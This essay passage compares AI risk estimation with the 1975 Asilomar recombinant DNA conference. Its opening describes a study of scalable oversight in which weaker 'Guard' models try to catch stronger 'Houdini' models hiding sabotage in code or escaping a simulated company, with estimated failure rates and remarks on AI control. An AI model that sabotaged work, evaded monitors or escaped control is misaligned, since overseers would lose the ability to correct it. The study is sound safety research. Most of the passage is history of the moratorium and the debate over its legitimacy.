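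Their method starts with games between a "Guard", which stands for the overseer, and a stronger "Houdini", which tries to get past it. In one game the Guard looks for sabotage hidden in a computer program, and in another it tries to stop a simulated AI from breaking out of a company. From the results each model gets a score as Guard (G) and another as Houdini (H), on the Elo scale that chess players use. The Guard's chance of winning is then

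p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard that scores 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven. The researchers next fit a line relating these scores to each model's general ability, so they can extrapolate to stronger systems. Oversight can also happen in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the researchers multiply the stages' chances of success.

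For a system 400 points above its first overseer in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7 percent of the time in a debate game, 13.5 percent in the party game Mafia, 10.0 percent in the sabotage game and 9.4 percent in the escape game. The debate figure is barely above the 50 percent a judge would get by tossing a coin. Tegmark told the newspaper that he had found a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. That is close to the failure rates in the other three games, but Engels and colleagues do not offer these rates as a real estimate, which they say would first require more realistic games.

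The researchers list serious limits to their work. They told the models to behave deceptively, and a system that deceives on its own may behave differently. They treated the stages as independent, although mistakes might compound. Another AI model decided who won the escape game. The quantity is also not a constant, since it depends on the system, the overseer and how often the test recurs. If each new generation of AI had a 10 percent chance of escaping, the chance that humans were still in control would fall below one half after seven generations.

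A comparable calculation for AI is probably not possible yet. The physicists of the 1940s had one main reaction to worry about, and they understood the forces involved. They could assume the worst about every uncertain quantity and still find that the reaction would die out, whereas assuming the worst about an AI far more capable than its overseers leads to the conclusion that it escapes. Unlike nitrogen, an AI system might also learn what its overseers look for and change its behavior.

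The nearest counterpart to the physicists' pessimism is research on AI control, which looks for safeguards that hold even if the model is trying to defeat them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a proposed structure for arguing that such safeguards are sufficient, but notes that nobody has demonstrated a complete argument. It also finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors) in production. Control methods may give real and useful bounds for systems of limited ability, but the proposal concerns systems that surpass people.

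Without a calculation, people can only guess at the risk, and the published guesses, some by AI company leaders, range from negligible to more likely than not. Tegmark is right that a company should have to show its reasoning, since others can then attack it. But people can also trust a number more than they should. Engels and colleagues call the Compton story apocryphal but give his estimate as less than three in 100,000, which is ten times the figure in Buck's article as Nautilus reports it, and ninety times the one in The Guardian.

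Even with a sound estimate, someone would still have to decide how high a probability is acceptable. The paper takes inspiration from aviation and nuclear power, where federal regulators with a mandate from Congress set the limits. According to the paper, these are less than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours and less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. If a company calculated its own Compton constant and then decided that the result was low enough, it would be doing what Compton told Buck he had done.

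## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the Asilomar conference, 1973–1975

Thirty years after physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether a bomb could set off a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere's nitrogen, molecular biologists faced a danger that nobody knew how to calculate. They postponed the experiments that worried them most, told the press, and then met to agree on how to resume them.

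### What the new method made possible

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually tells a cell how to make one protein. Bacteria carry some of their genes on plasmids, small rings of DNA that they copy as they grow and can pass to one another. In 1972 Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA at particular points and leaves "sticky" ends. Any two pieces it cuts can join, whatever species they come from. A biologist could now open a plasmid, splice in a gene from a toad or a fruit fly, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which would copy the foreign gene as it multiplied. This gave researchers enough copies of a single gene to study it, and bacteria might one day make useful proteins too.

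Nearly everyone used the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), some strains of which live in the human gut. Biologists were especially worried about giving it genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. A researcher might swallow some of the altered bacteria, which was easy to do when people still drew up cultures by mouth through a cotton-plugged pipette. The bacteria might then settle in the gut, multiply, and pass the genes to other bacteria and other people. If the genes got into human cells, they might cause cancer. Each step was uncertain, but nobody could retrieve the bacteria once they had spread.

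Many molecular biologists had trained as chemists or physicists and had learned little about handling germs. Several million people had received early polio vaccine contaminated with SV40 and showed no sign of extra cancers, which was reassuring.

### From a telephone call to a vote

In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford was planning an experiment of this kind. He wanted to use SV40 to carry bacterial genes into animal cells, and one step would have put the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. On 28 June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. In a later remark quoted by Fredrickson, Pollack called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", because it would be a disaster if one of the agents in the laboratories turned out to cause cancer in people.

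Berg was annoyed and found the danger hard to believe, but he asked other scientists what they thought. That summer he lectured at a school in Erice, Sicily. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes about eighty people there arguing over beer until midnight about the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering. In the fall Berg postponed the *E. coli* step because, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he could not say for certain that he and his staff were safe.

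Berg also organized a first, smaller meeting at Asilomar in January 1973, on the dangers of tumor viruses. Its hundred or so participants found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in people. Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives the research could save. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and now directed Cold Spring Harbor, could not accept this, because the dead could easily be people with no connection to the experiments and no share in the fame.

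The concern spread beyond tumor viruses in June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an annual research meeting in New Hampshire. Boyer told the audience that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. Someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." That afternoon two young researchers from Cambridge, England, Ed Ziff and John Sedat, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to schedule a discussion of the hazards.

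On the last morning of the conference, the participants who had not yet left discussed the matter for about half an hour. They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences, a private society that advises the US government, to set up a committee, and they agreed to publish the request. Singer and Söll drafted the request, which *Science* printed in September. They wrote that the new hybrids might advance knowledge and improve health, but that some might endanger laboratory workers and the public.

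### The Berg committee asks for a halt

The Academy asked Singer who should lead the committee, and she suggested Berg. He chose six colleagues, including Watson and the virologist David Baltimore, for a one-day meeting at MIT on 17 April 1974. By then other laboratories were asking for plasmids, some for the same kind of tumor virus experiment that Berg had given up. Time's *Doomsday* quotes him as "really shocked". Berg recalled another member, Norton Zinder, saying that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments.

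They announced their request at a press conference on 18 July, and *Science* published it as a letter eight days later. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment:

- Type 1 would build new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that those strains did not already have.
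- Type 2 would join DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

The committee asked only for careful thought before anyone linked ordinary animal DNA to plasmids. It asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early the next year. It admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

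Eleven people signed, four more than had met at MIT. Cohen had learned a day after the meeting that it included no plasmid experts. He feared that its requests would mainly affect his field and threatened to write his own letter. Berg invited him to sign, and Boyer and two other Stanford scientists also signed. The signers therefore included the people who could most easily do the experiments in question, which made the request more credible.

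The Academy had asked Berg to take on the task, but his group became an official Academy committee only in late May, more than a month after its members had agreed on the halt. It did so because Philip Handler, the Academy's president, did not want the request for a halt to look like a private letter among scientists. Even then the committee could only advise, and it neither had nor claimed authority over laboratories in the United States or abroad.

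### Why the moratorium held

In *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for a research institute concerned with AI risk, Grace (2015) concludes that everyone complied with the moratorium, including scientists who disagreed with it. The National Library of Medicine also reports full compliance. Nobody was responsible for checking, so these accounts probably mean only that no breach became known. However, rivals in a small and competitive field had good reason to report one.

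The field's small size also helped in other ways. Few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders knew each other and shared funders. The NIH paid for most of the American research and some of the European, so a scientist who defied a request the Academy had endorsed might have had trouble getting the next grant. Grace says that nobody enforced the moratorium, but Fredrickson notes that the French agency that reviewed research grants imposed a similar one in the summer of 1974.

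The terms were easy to comply with. Because the committee named two types of experiment, everyone could tell what was off limits, and most researchers could carry on with other work. Grace reports that the committee kept the list short partly so that others would accept it. Because a meeting was promised for early 1975, scientists knew roughly how long they would have to wait, and those who thought the fears exaggerated could expect to argue the point within months.

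Nuclear physics was also a small field in 1939, but Szilard's plan to withhold fission results failed. He had no institution behind him and no date for ending the secrecy, and Joliot's group refused to join because it needed to publish to win funds. The biologists' funders, by contrast, supported restraint. The National Library of Medicine calls the biologists' halt the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. That seems fair, because the physicists who censored themselves in 1940 withheld their papers but continued their experiments.

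Good intentions alone might not have been enough to make the moratorium hold. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, had worked on hybrids of SV40 and a virus that causes cold-like symptoms, and wanted anyone who received samples to promise to take precautions. The NIH eventually required outside researchers to sign such a promise, and a number of them broke it. Following Lewis's rule took continuing care inside each laboratory, where outsiders could not see it. Avoiding the two types of experiment covered by the moratorium was simpler, and anyone who did one would have had to hide the results.

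### Who came to Asilomar

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at a conference center in Pacific Grove, California. Berg took suggestions for invitations but decided the final list himself. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues explain that they invited people chosen by the session chairmen, scientists who were doing or planning recombinant DNA research, and experts who could help assess the hazards. They did not seek official representatives of governments or scientific bodies.

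Counts of attendance at the conference differ depending on whether they include the press, the lawyers, the Academy's staff and the organizers. The organizers counted 155 people, with 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. Fredrickson writes of about 150 molecular biologists, but his list of participants has more than 140 people besides the reporters, including some lawyers and officials. About 140 participants and 16 reporters is a reasonable estimate.

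The reporters, from publications as different as *Nature* and *Rolling Stone*, agreed to file no stories until the conference ended. This let scientists speak without being quoted in the next day's papers, but the public could not respond until the participants had voted.

Three working groups prepared recommendations. Richard Novick's covered plasmids and phages (viruses that infect bacteria), Aaron Shatkin's covered animal viruses, and Donald Brown's covered DNA from animals and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus.

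### Monday and Tuesday

Baltimore opened the conference by saying that the hazards mattered more than the benefits or the biology. He warned that if the participants could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. Berg admitted that the organizers had no experience in how to reach a decision. Scientific talks took up most of the day. Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, from Britain, presented evidence that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. After lunch the lawyer Harold Green praised the moratorium and told the scientists that the government would ultimately decide policy.

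On Tuesday Novick's group proposed strict and detailed rules. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist at Stanford, feared that the group's recommendations might become law. Anderson asked the group's members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. Watson called for an end to the moratorium without such categorical restrictions. Singer immediately asked him what had changed in the six months since he had signed the letter.

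Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, asked whether anyone believed that the work carried no hazard at all. Until then the participants had mostly discussed physical containment, meaning equipment and rooms that keep microbes in. In a session that afternoon, which was not on the printed program, Brenner pressed for "biological containment", which meant breeding bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside the laboratory. The idea was not new, but it gave the participants a way to resolve their argument, because safer microbes might make more experiments acceptable. Some of the phage specialists stayed up that night and had a design for a safer phage by morning.

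Shatkin's virus group learned only on arrival that it was supposed to bring a finished report, and it wrote two pages. It recommended resuming most work under existing rules for moderately risky tumor viruses. Lewis alone dissented. He wanted researchers to wait for safer bacteria and phages before recombining animal virus DNA. A day later the group issued an amended report, which all its members signed, recommending both physical and biological containment for experiments that put such DNA into bacteria.

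### Wednesday and the lawyers

On Wednesday morning the participants received an open letter from the activist group Science for the People that demanded public participation, but they did not formally discuss it. In the afternoon Brown's group presented its report. It put every "shotgun" experiment, in which a researcher inserts random fragments from an organism's entire DNA, into its highest hazard class. This dismayed scientists who had no access to a high-containment laboratory.

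After dinner Daniel Singer, a lawyer and Maxine Singer's husband, led a panel on law and ethics. He reminded the scientists that the public paid for the research and would want a say. Alexander Capron, a law professor, told them that some regulation was necessary and that government would insist on taking part. Then Roger Dworkin, also a law professor, explained how courts might hold them liable if their work injured anyone, and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might even have the final word on laboratory rules.

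Dworkin (1978), in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, recalls that legal points any lawyer would have found elementary struck the scientists as "novel, shocking, and frightening". He had advised them to err on the side of overregulating themselves if they wanted to avoid outside control. The organizing committee worked most of the night on a statement for the conference to adopt, and several drafters told Dworkin the next day that the legal discussion had strongly influenced it. Fear of lawsuits and outside control probably made the rules stricter, but the organizers also had their own reasons for caution, since they had called for the moratorium long before any lawyer spoke.

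### The vote on Thursday

The printed program set aside Thursday morning for "discussion and adoption" of a conference statement, but according to Grace, the organizers hoped to avoid a formal vote because they doubted that the participants would agree. The participants received the statement of some 2,500 words at 8:30, began to discuss it at 9:00, and had to finish by noon.

Brenner soon forced a show of hands on the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over," and an overwhelming majority voted in favor. The discussion then grew heated. People proposed amendments so quickly that Dworkin struggled to write them down. When people asked for more time, the organizers replied that the text was not a legal document and didn't have to be perfect. Lederberg complained that the organizers were railroading the group, and a member of one working group protested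 that the committee had "prostituted" that group's report.

As the lunch bell rang, Berg asked who favored the whole text as a provisional statement. Cohen objected that he could not support something without seeing its wording. Four or five people voted against it, and Fredrickson's sources name five: Cohen, Lederberg, Watson, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky.

There was less agreement than such a large majority suggests. Anderson, one of the sharpest critics, voted yes because he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative. Cohen and Boyer later claimed that the unpleasant atmosphere had made scientists afraid to vote as they believed, although Cohen himself voted no. Dworkin compares the conference to a New England town meeting of the seventeenth or eighteenth century, where a few leading men proposed measures and the townspeople ratified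 them. But the first vote, on whether to go ahead with safeguards, seems to show what most participants wanted, since the question was short and clear.

After the vote, the organizers revised the text again to reflect the discussion and the letters that participants later sent them. They also dropped one of its six sections, which the participants had never discussed, reasoning that it mainly concerned American institutions. The Academy approved the final version on 20 May, and *Science* published it in June.

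### Matching the containment to the hazard

In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out a simple principle: the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They conceded that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". There were four levels of containment:

| Level | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
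|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Laboratory coats, plugged or mechanical pipettes, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | New kinds of organism that seem no more likely to spread or cause disease | No mouth pipetting, laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that sprays droplets |
| Moderate | A real chance of an agent that could cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, filters, air pressure that keeps microbes in, and only weakened bacteria and plasmids or phages |
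| High | Possible severe disease or disruption | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of all exhaust air and waste, and rigorously tested weakened microbes |

In 1971 Berg had postponed an experiment that would have put SV40 genes into *E. coli*. Under the new rules, it needed a moderate-risk laboratory, as well as bacteria and a plasmid or phage shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory. Biologists were only starting to make such microbes, so researchers could not do the experiment as soon as the moratorium ended. Existing plasmids would do if a researcher used only a purified piece of the virus and had shown that the piece had no part in causing tumors. That work still required a moderate-risk laboratory until safer plasmids became available, when it could move to a low-risk one.

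Because toads are cold-blooded, a researcher could put random fragments of toad DNA into *E. coli* in a low-risk laboratory, using the safest bacteria and plasmids available, unless the animal made something known to be dangerous, such as a toxin. The same experiment with monkey DNA required a moderate-risk laboratory and weakened microbes, because the DNA of warm-blooded animals, especially primates, was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The hazard rating therefore depended on where the DNA came from and how well scientists understood it, as well as on the bacterium.

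The organizers temporarily ruled out cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten liters of bacteria that could make harmful products.

Scientists could revise this system as they learned more, but it depended on knowledge they didn't have. Berg and colleagues admitted that little was known about whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside the lab, or whether foreign DNA would help them do so. Molecular biologists generally did not do this research, so they would need help from people who studied infection and microbes in nature.

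### From a provisional statement to NIH guidelines

The NIH had set up the advisory committee that Berg's group had requested. The committee first met on 28 February, the day after the conference, and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. The participants had voted on the statement in a hurry, the organizers had not yet redrafted it, and the Academy had not reviewed it. Because government officials had authority over the grants, the rules had an official basis that the moratorium had lacked.

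The NIH issued full guidelines in July 1976. They kept the two kinds of containment that the Asilomar participants had agreed on and gave each a scale. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, the airlocks and showers of laboratories that handle the deadliest germs. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant ordinary K-12, which rarely settles in the human bowel. EK2 meant K-12 so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, scientists also had to test the bacteria's safety by feeding them to animals. Each type of experiment needed a rating on both scales.

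The NIH could withhold grants from anyone who ignored the guidelines, but they were not law. Private companies, which the NIH could not control through grants, followed them voluntarily. Congress considered bills on laboratory research but passed none. Grace thinks this suited the scientists, who had largely written the rules and could have them loosened as fears faded.

In 1977 scientists at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that there was no serious risk of turning K-12, a laboratory strain of E. coli, into a dangerous gut germ. The NIH did not relax its guidelines on recombinant DNA research much until the end of 1978, and by 2015 they placed few limits on research. Biologists still disagree about whether the scientists of 1975 should have known that the danger was slight. Anderson and Smith had given them some of the evidence on the first day of the Asilomar conference,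 but that evidence concerned K-12 and did not show what tumor virus genes might do.

The organizers had planned for this uncertainty by starting with strict rules and telling scientists to revise them. The rules might still have failed against a real danger. Grace notes that the weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than scientists had believed, so they would have protected people less well than the guidelines assumed.

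## Who was left out of Asilomar, and the dispute over whether it mattered

The Asilomar rules affected laboratory staff, the towns around the laboratories and possibly everyone else, but nearly all the people who adopted them were molecular biologists. Critics objected before the conference ended, and historians are still arguing about it. The complaints, some much stronger than others, concern who attended, which subjects the organizers allowed, why the scientists wanted rules, and how they reached their decision.

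### The letter from Science for the People

On the third morning, participants received an open letter from nine biologists at Harvard, MIT and Boston University who belonged to Science for the People, a radical movement of scientists. One of them, Jonathan Beckwith, had led the team that first isolated a gene, in 1969. In *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA*, Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues wrote that decisions at this stage of the research "must not be made without public participation". They did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely alone, and they wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had more say.

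The signers had no mandate from the public either, but they didn't need one to ask for a process that would include the public.

Defenders of the conference answer that its opponents chose to stay away. The two histories that Fredrickson compared agree that Berg invited Beckwith, who did not come. It is unclear whether anyone invited Jonathan King, another signer. Dworkin calls their absence a boycott and thinks it was their only practical choice. They were probably too few to block a statement or to win one against the research. Accepting a compromise, or attending and voting no, would have given the result moral authority and undercut their own demand for public participation. Inviting one or two dissenting biologists would not have met that demand anyway. Staying away left them free to criticize the conference.

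Dworkin also writes that the dissenters opposed all recombinant DNA research. Their letter did not go that far, though the group's later position came closer. In Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, members called for an immediate moratorium on all work that combined genes from organisms not known to exchange them naturally. The moratorium would cover industry and biological warfare research as well as universities, and would last while the country developed democratic procedures for deciding. Members also wrote to the NIH's advisory committee, complaining that many people's criticisms had been "brushed aside".

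### Who had a seat

By Dworkin's count, scientists outnumbered policy experts by about thirty-five to one. Reporters called the four policy experts "the lawyers". Three were law professors, one of whom also worked for a law firm, and the fourth, Maxine Singer's husband Daniel, was vice president of an institute for bioethics. The participant list Fredrickson prints includes nobody from a trade union, an environmental group or a city government, although laboratory technicians would have been among the first to fall ill. It does include scientists from Merck, General Electric and three other companies, and one from an Army medical research institute.

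Other critics thought the conference had the wrong scientists. Ephraim Anderson, the British bacteriologist who had challenged one of the working groups, told an interviewer in May 1975 that the participants were "a bunch of innocents abroad". Apart from a handful, he said, they had never handled dangerous germs. He still thought so in 1990. Philippe Kourilsky, who voted against the statement, thought the conference lacked ecologists with a global point of view. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, points to the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons. The immunologist Niels Jerne, whom the organizers had invited onto their committee, also did not take part, for reasons that remain unclear.

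The complaint that Asilomar had too few specialists in infectious disease is hard to answer because it judges the conference by its own aim of safety. Few participants had the background to weigh the evidence that Anderson and William Smith presented on the laboratory strain K-12. Specialists might have spared the biologists some needless precautions, but they might also have doubted that weakened bacteria would die as reliably as their designers hoped. Without them, the rules were probably too strict in some places and too lax in others.

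The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whose list of the conference's limitations Fredrickson summarizes, suggested that the organizers could have asked medical microbiologists and other health specialists to nominate participants, issued an open call for papers, and approached environmental groups and organizations concerned with workers' health. Krimsky admitted that they would then have risked losing control of the issues, but that is a strong objection only if they were entitled to control them.

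### What the organizers set aside

The conference dealt with accidents. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the working groups had a mandate to identify possible biological hazards and gather evidence about them. Grace reports that the conference explicitly excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of people. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), a news service critical of genetic engineering, wrote that the focus was "on the means, not the ends".

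The main defense is that a broader agenda would have produced no agreement. In 2000 one of the four lawyers, evidently Alexander Capron, brought many of the original leaders back to Asilomar, along with historians, ethicists, social scientists and government officials. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), he recalls their consensus that the 1975 meeting had succeeded only because the organizers deliberately limited it to questions of safety. This is plausible, since the 1975 participants could barely agree about containment in three and a half days.

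Setting a subject aside does little harm if somebody takes it up in time, as happened with human genetics. In 1982 a presidential commission on bioethics published a report on it, and a working group of the NIH's recombinant DNA committee then wrote guidance for experiments that put genes into patients. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who chaired that group, describes this in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. By then the committee included people with social as well as scientific perspectives, and it reviewed proposals one by one. The first authorized experiment took place in 1990. Martin Cline of UCLA had tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without authorization in 1980, but the NIH was able to penalize him under existing rules.

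Commercial questions came up again sooner. Stanford applied for a patent on Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer's method in November 1974, three months before the conference. By 1980 companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly were voluntarily submitting their plans to the NIH committee, which had to decide whether to meet in private to protect their secrets. Discussing commerce at the conference might have prepared officials for such decisions, though few of the participants knew much about industry.

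Some admirers of the conference worried that it had left out weapons. The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project had helped found, praised the biologists in April 1976 for their "unprecedented restraint and caution". It also warned that the techniques might spread to 111 countries, and even to individual researchers, who could misuse them for biological weapons. Five Soviet scientists had attended Asilomar, and one of them said at the close that the scientific community could still be undivided in a politically divided world. By then the Soviet government was setting up a secret program to develop biological weapons, partly by genetic engineering. Western governments came to understand the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

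A discussion in California would hardly have stopped a secret state program. According to Grace, David Baltimore has since said that natural organisms are still more promising as weapons than engineered ones. The omission may therefore have done little harm, but the organizers could not have known that in 1975.

The participants could not postpone the question of whether anyone should do this research at all, because resuming the experiments meant deciding that someone should. Dworkin writes that nobody at the conference raised the possibility of not doing it. He thought raising it would have been pointless by then, since the method was already well known and had excited biologists everywhere. But the participants still made that choice for everyone else, without discussing it.

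### Whether the aim was to avoid outside control

Dworkin noticed that, with one exception, the chairs ignored questions about public policy or ruled them out of order until Wednesday night. Speakers repeatedly said it was crucial to avoid outside control. *Trust in Science*, an article about later calls to ban the editing of inheritable human genes, quotes Berg as writing that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". The article treats this fear as a reason for the measures they took.

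The fear helps explain why the conference adopted strict rules in 1975, but not why biologists raised the alarm in 1973 and 1974. No official was then proposing to regulate recombinant DNA, and hardly anyone outside the field had heard of it. Scientists who wanted only to be left alone would have done better to keep quiet. Instead, Berg's committee told the press and asked a government agency to write guidelines. Fredrickson thinks the scientists risked the freedom their work depended on by restricting themselves.

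Dworkin makes a similar defense of the organizers. They halted their own work, warned the public, invited their opponents and the press, and risked their colleagues' anger, and he finds it hard to believe that any of them ended up better off. (He says the halt lasted two years, but it lasted only seven months.) He acknowledges that one could call them self-serving competitors for scientific glory and self-appointed judges of risks that other people must bear. But he thinks that blaming them for not involving the public enough amounts to blaming six scientists for lacking a wisdom that the rest of humanity has never had either. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg did not want to answer when asked whether he regretted speaking out.

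Some of the organizers later opposed the system they had asked for. Walters recalls that in 1980 and 1981 they were among those who wanted to abolish the NIH committee and make the remaining rules voluntary. By then most biologists thought the danger was slight, so this does not show that the organizers had been insincere.

Dworkin thought that even honest scientists should not write the rules for their own work, because people can accuse them of being foxes guarding a chicken coop and they have no way to disprove it. He argued that whoever decides such a controversial matter should not be open to a criticism that nobody can answer, whether or not it is fair. This is a better argument than an attack on the organizers' motives, because it applies to any group of experts in their position.

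### Policy made in a semi-private meeting

Joshua Lederberg complained that the organizers were "railroading" the participants, but he was not an ally of Science for the People. The three best-known opponents of the statement, Lederberg, Watson and Cohen, feared excessive restriction or objected to the unfinished wording. The haste was a fault, but it did not simply silence the cautious side. The virologist Andrew Lewis came closest to being a cautious dissenter, and his working group had moved toward his position the day before.

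The NIH's advisory committee turned Asilomar's provisional statement into interim rules the next day, so citizens had no chance to comment before officials acted on it.

Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* says that Edward Kennedy, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, opened hearings on possible federal regulation in April 1975, and accuses him of exploiting the issue. Later writers attribute to him the complaint that the scientists had been making public policy in private. The complaint is partly unfair, since sixteen reporters watched the sessions and the organizers taped them. But the reporters had agreed to publish nothing until the conference ended, and Walters, who admires it, concedes its "semi-private character" and narrow invitation list.

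A letter Kennedy sent to the NIH in July 1976, just after the agency issued its full guidelines, shows what he wanted instead. He was pleased that the NIH had involved "knowledgeable people from outside the medical research and scientific communities". The agency had put its draft through a public review, in which Walters took part. Kennedy expected the NIH to keep updating the guidelines in response to the public's concerns, and said his subcommittee would take whatever action was needed to have all sectors of research follow them. Within seventeen months of the conference, he was praising a federal agency for doing some of what the Asilomar organizers had not.

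Publicity did not calm people as the scientists had hoped. Time reported in 1977 that they left Asilomar thinking they had eased public fears, but that newspapers then alarmed the country with exaggerated prophecies of doom. Fredrickson remembers the first reports as mostly respectful. Both accounts may be right, since the reporters who attended the conference understood the subject better than those who covered it later.

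### Dworkin on the expert town meeting

Dworkin credited the Asilomar scientists with real self-restraint, and he thought that inviting foreign scientists had made other countries more likely to proceed carefully. He did not think the conference had failed morally. Nor did he fault it for lifting the moratorium, since people can make that criticism of any body whose conclusion they dislike. But he concluded that governments should not rely on such meetings in the future.

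Dworkin gave several reasons. An expert meeting has only moral authority, and the participants could bind nobody. Legislators could give such a meeting legal power, but he thought that would be a mistake. The old New England town meetings drew their authority from real consensus, while Asilomar appeared to have consensus only because its strongest opponents were absent. Decisions about science also involve economics, ethics, administration and careful use of language. Dworkin said the participants reacted "to law with fear, to language with contempt, and to ethics with tolerant disregard".

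His other two reasons apply to any meeting of this kind. Such a meeting cannot take place until a discovery exists and scientists are excited about it, and by then the most basic choices have already been made. Dworkin could hardly imagine a forum meeting earlier in a technology's development than Asilomar had, yet he thought it still came too late. A meeting of experts also cannot control the government, which he considered the most likely abuser of science, and the conference itself depended on federal money.

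The first reason now looks weaker than the others. The participants had little power of their own, but the NIH could enforce their rules through its grants almost at once. A group with no mandate had in effect written binding conditions for a whole field, which is nearly the opposite of the problem Dworkin described. He did recognize that the government had intended from the start to base its action on the conference's conclusions. His point about consensus is also slightly overstated, because Lewis, Roy Curtiss and a few other participants argued for caution, though none of them argued that the public should decide.

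### What the absence of disasters shows

In 1978, Dworkin wrote that some of the promised benefits of the research had begun to emerge and none of the threatened harms had. No epidemic is known to have come from the kind of laboratory bacteria that worried people in 1975. These outcomes alone do not show that leaving people out did no damage.

The record does show that the danger was small. The first few years are weak evidence because laboratories were using strict containment. The years after the early 1980s are better evidence because the NIH had dropped most of its restrictions and many more laboratories were doing the experiments. Grace adds that DNA often moves between organisms in nature, which scientists didn't know at the time of the conference, so the new combinations were less unusual than they seemed.

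The participants were not necessarily foolish to worry. Walters argues that nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harms, and he says caution caused a delay of two or three years at most. He thinks the bigger mistake was the lack of a clear procedure for revising the 1976 guidelines, which made any proposal to relax them look like a breach. Fredrickson goes further and argues that neither the absence of disasters nor the later benefits should count in judging the conference. He also found the rules paradoxical because they limited the experiments that could have measured the risks.

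The absence of disasters is awkward for both sides. If the danger was slight, the longer moratorium that Science for the People wanted would have delayed useful research and prevented little harm. The organizers, however, cannot claim to have averted a catastrophe. The most lasting practical benefit was probably better laboratory safety in general. According to Grace, Berg and the geneticist George Church both named it as one of the conference's most important results.

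None of this settles who should have decided. A surgeon who operates without consent wrongs the patient even if the operation goes well. Perhaps most of the public would have accepted the same small risk for the same benefits, but the good outcome does not make up for failing to ask them. It also gives little reassurance about the next technology, because the experts might be just as sincere but less lucky.

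### Asilomar as a model for other fields

Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's legacy lies less in its rules than in the approach it established, in which scientists take responsibility for governing themselves. This is supposed to earn public trust and keep research free. Hurlbut thinks it may win acquiescence for a while but has ultimately produced "reactive distrust".

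He is right that people have copied the model. In 2010, researchers who study deliberately altering the climate met at Asilomar to discuss rules for their own work, and *Asilomar Case Summary* cites a magazine report of the time titled "Climate Hackers want to write their own rules". Some of the scientists who had called for restraint in the 1970s joined the debate on editing human genes around 2015 and, according to *Trust in Science*, referred to Asilomar as the "original discussions". Alyssa Botelho notes that scholars who study science and society have long criticized the conference as insular. She thinks people who want socially responsible biotechnology could learn more from Science for the People.

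The claim about distrust is harder to test, because so much else has affected trust in science since 1975 that neither Hurlbut nor Walters can show how much Asilomar contributed. The fights over laboratories that began in American cities in 1976 fit Hurlbut's account. Walters argues instead that raising safety questions before anyone was harmed increased public confidence. He contrasts this with the false reassurances people later received about the blood supply during the AIDS epidemic and beef during the mad cow crisis.

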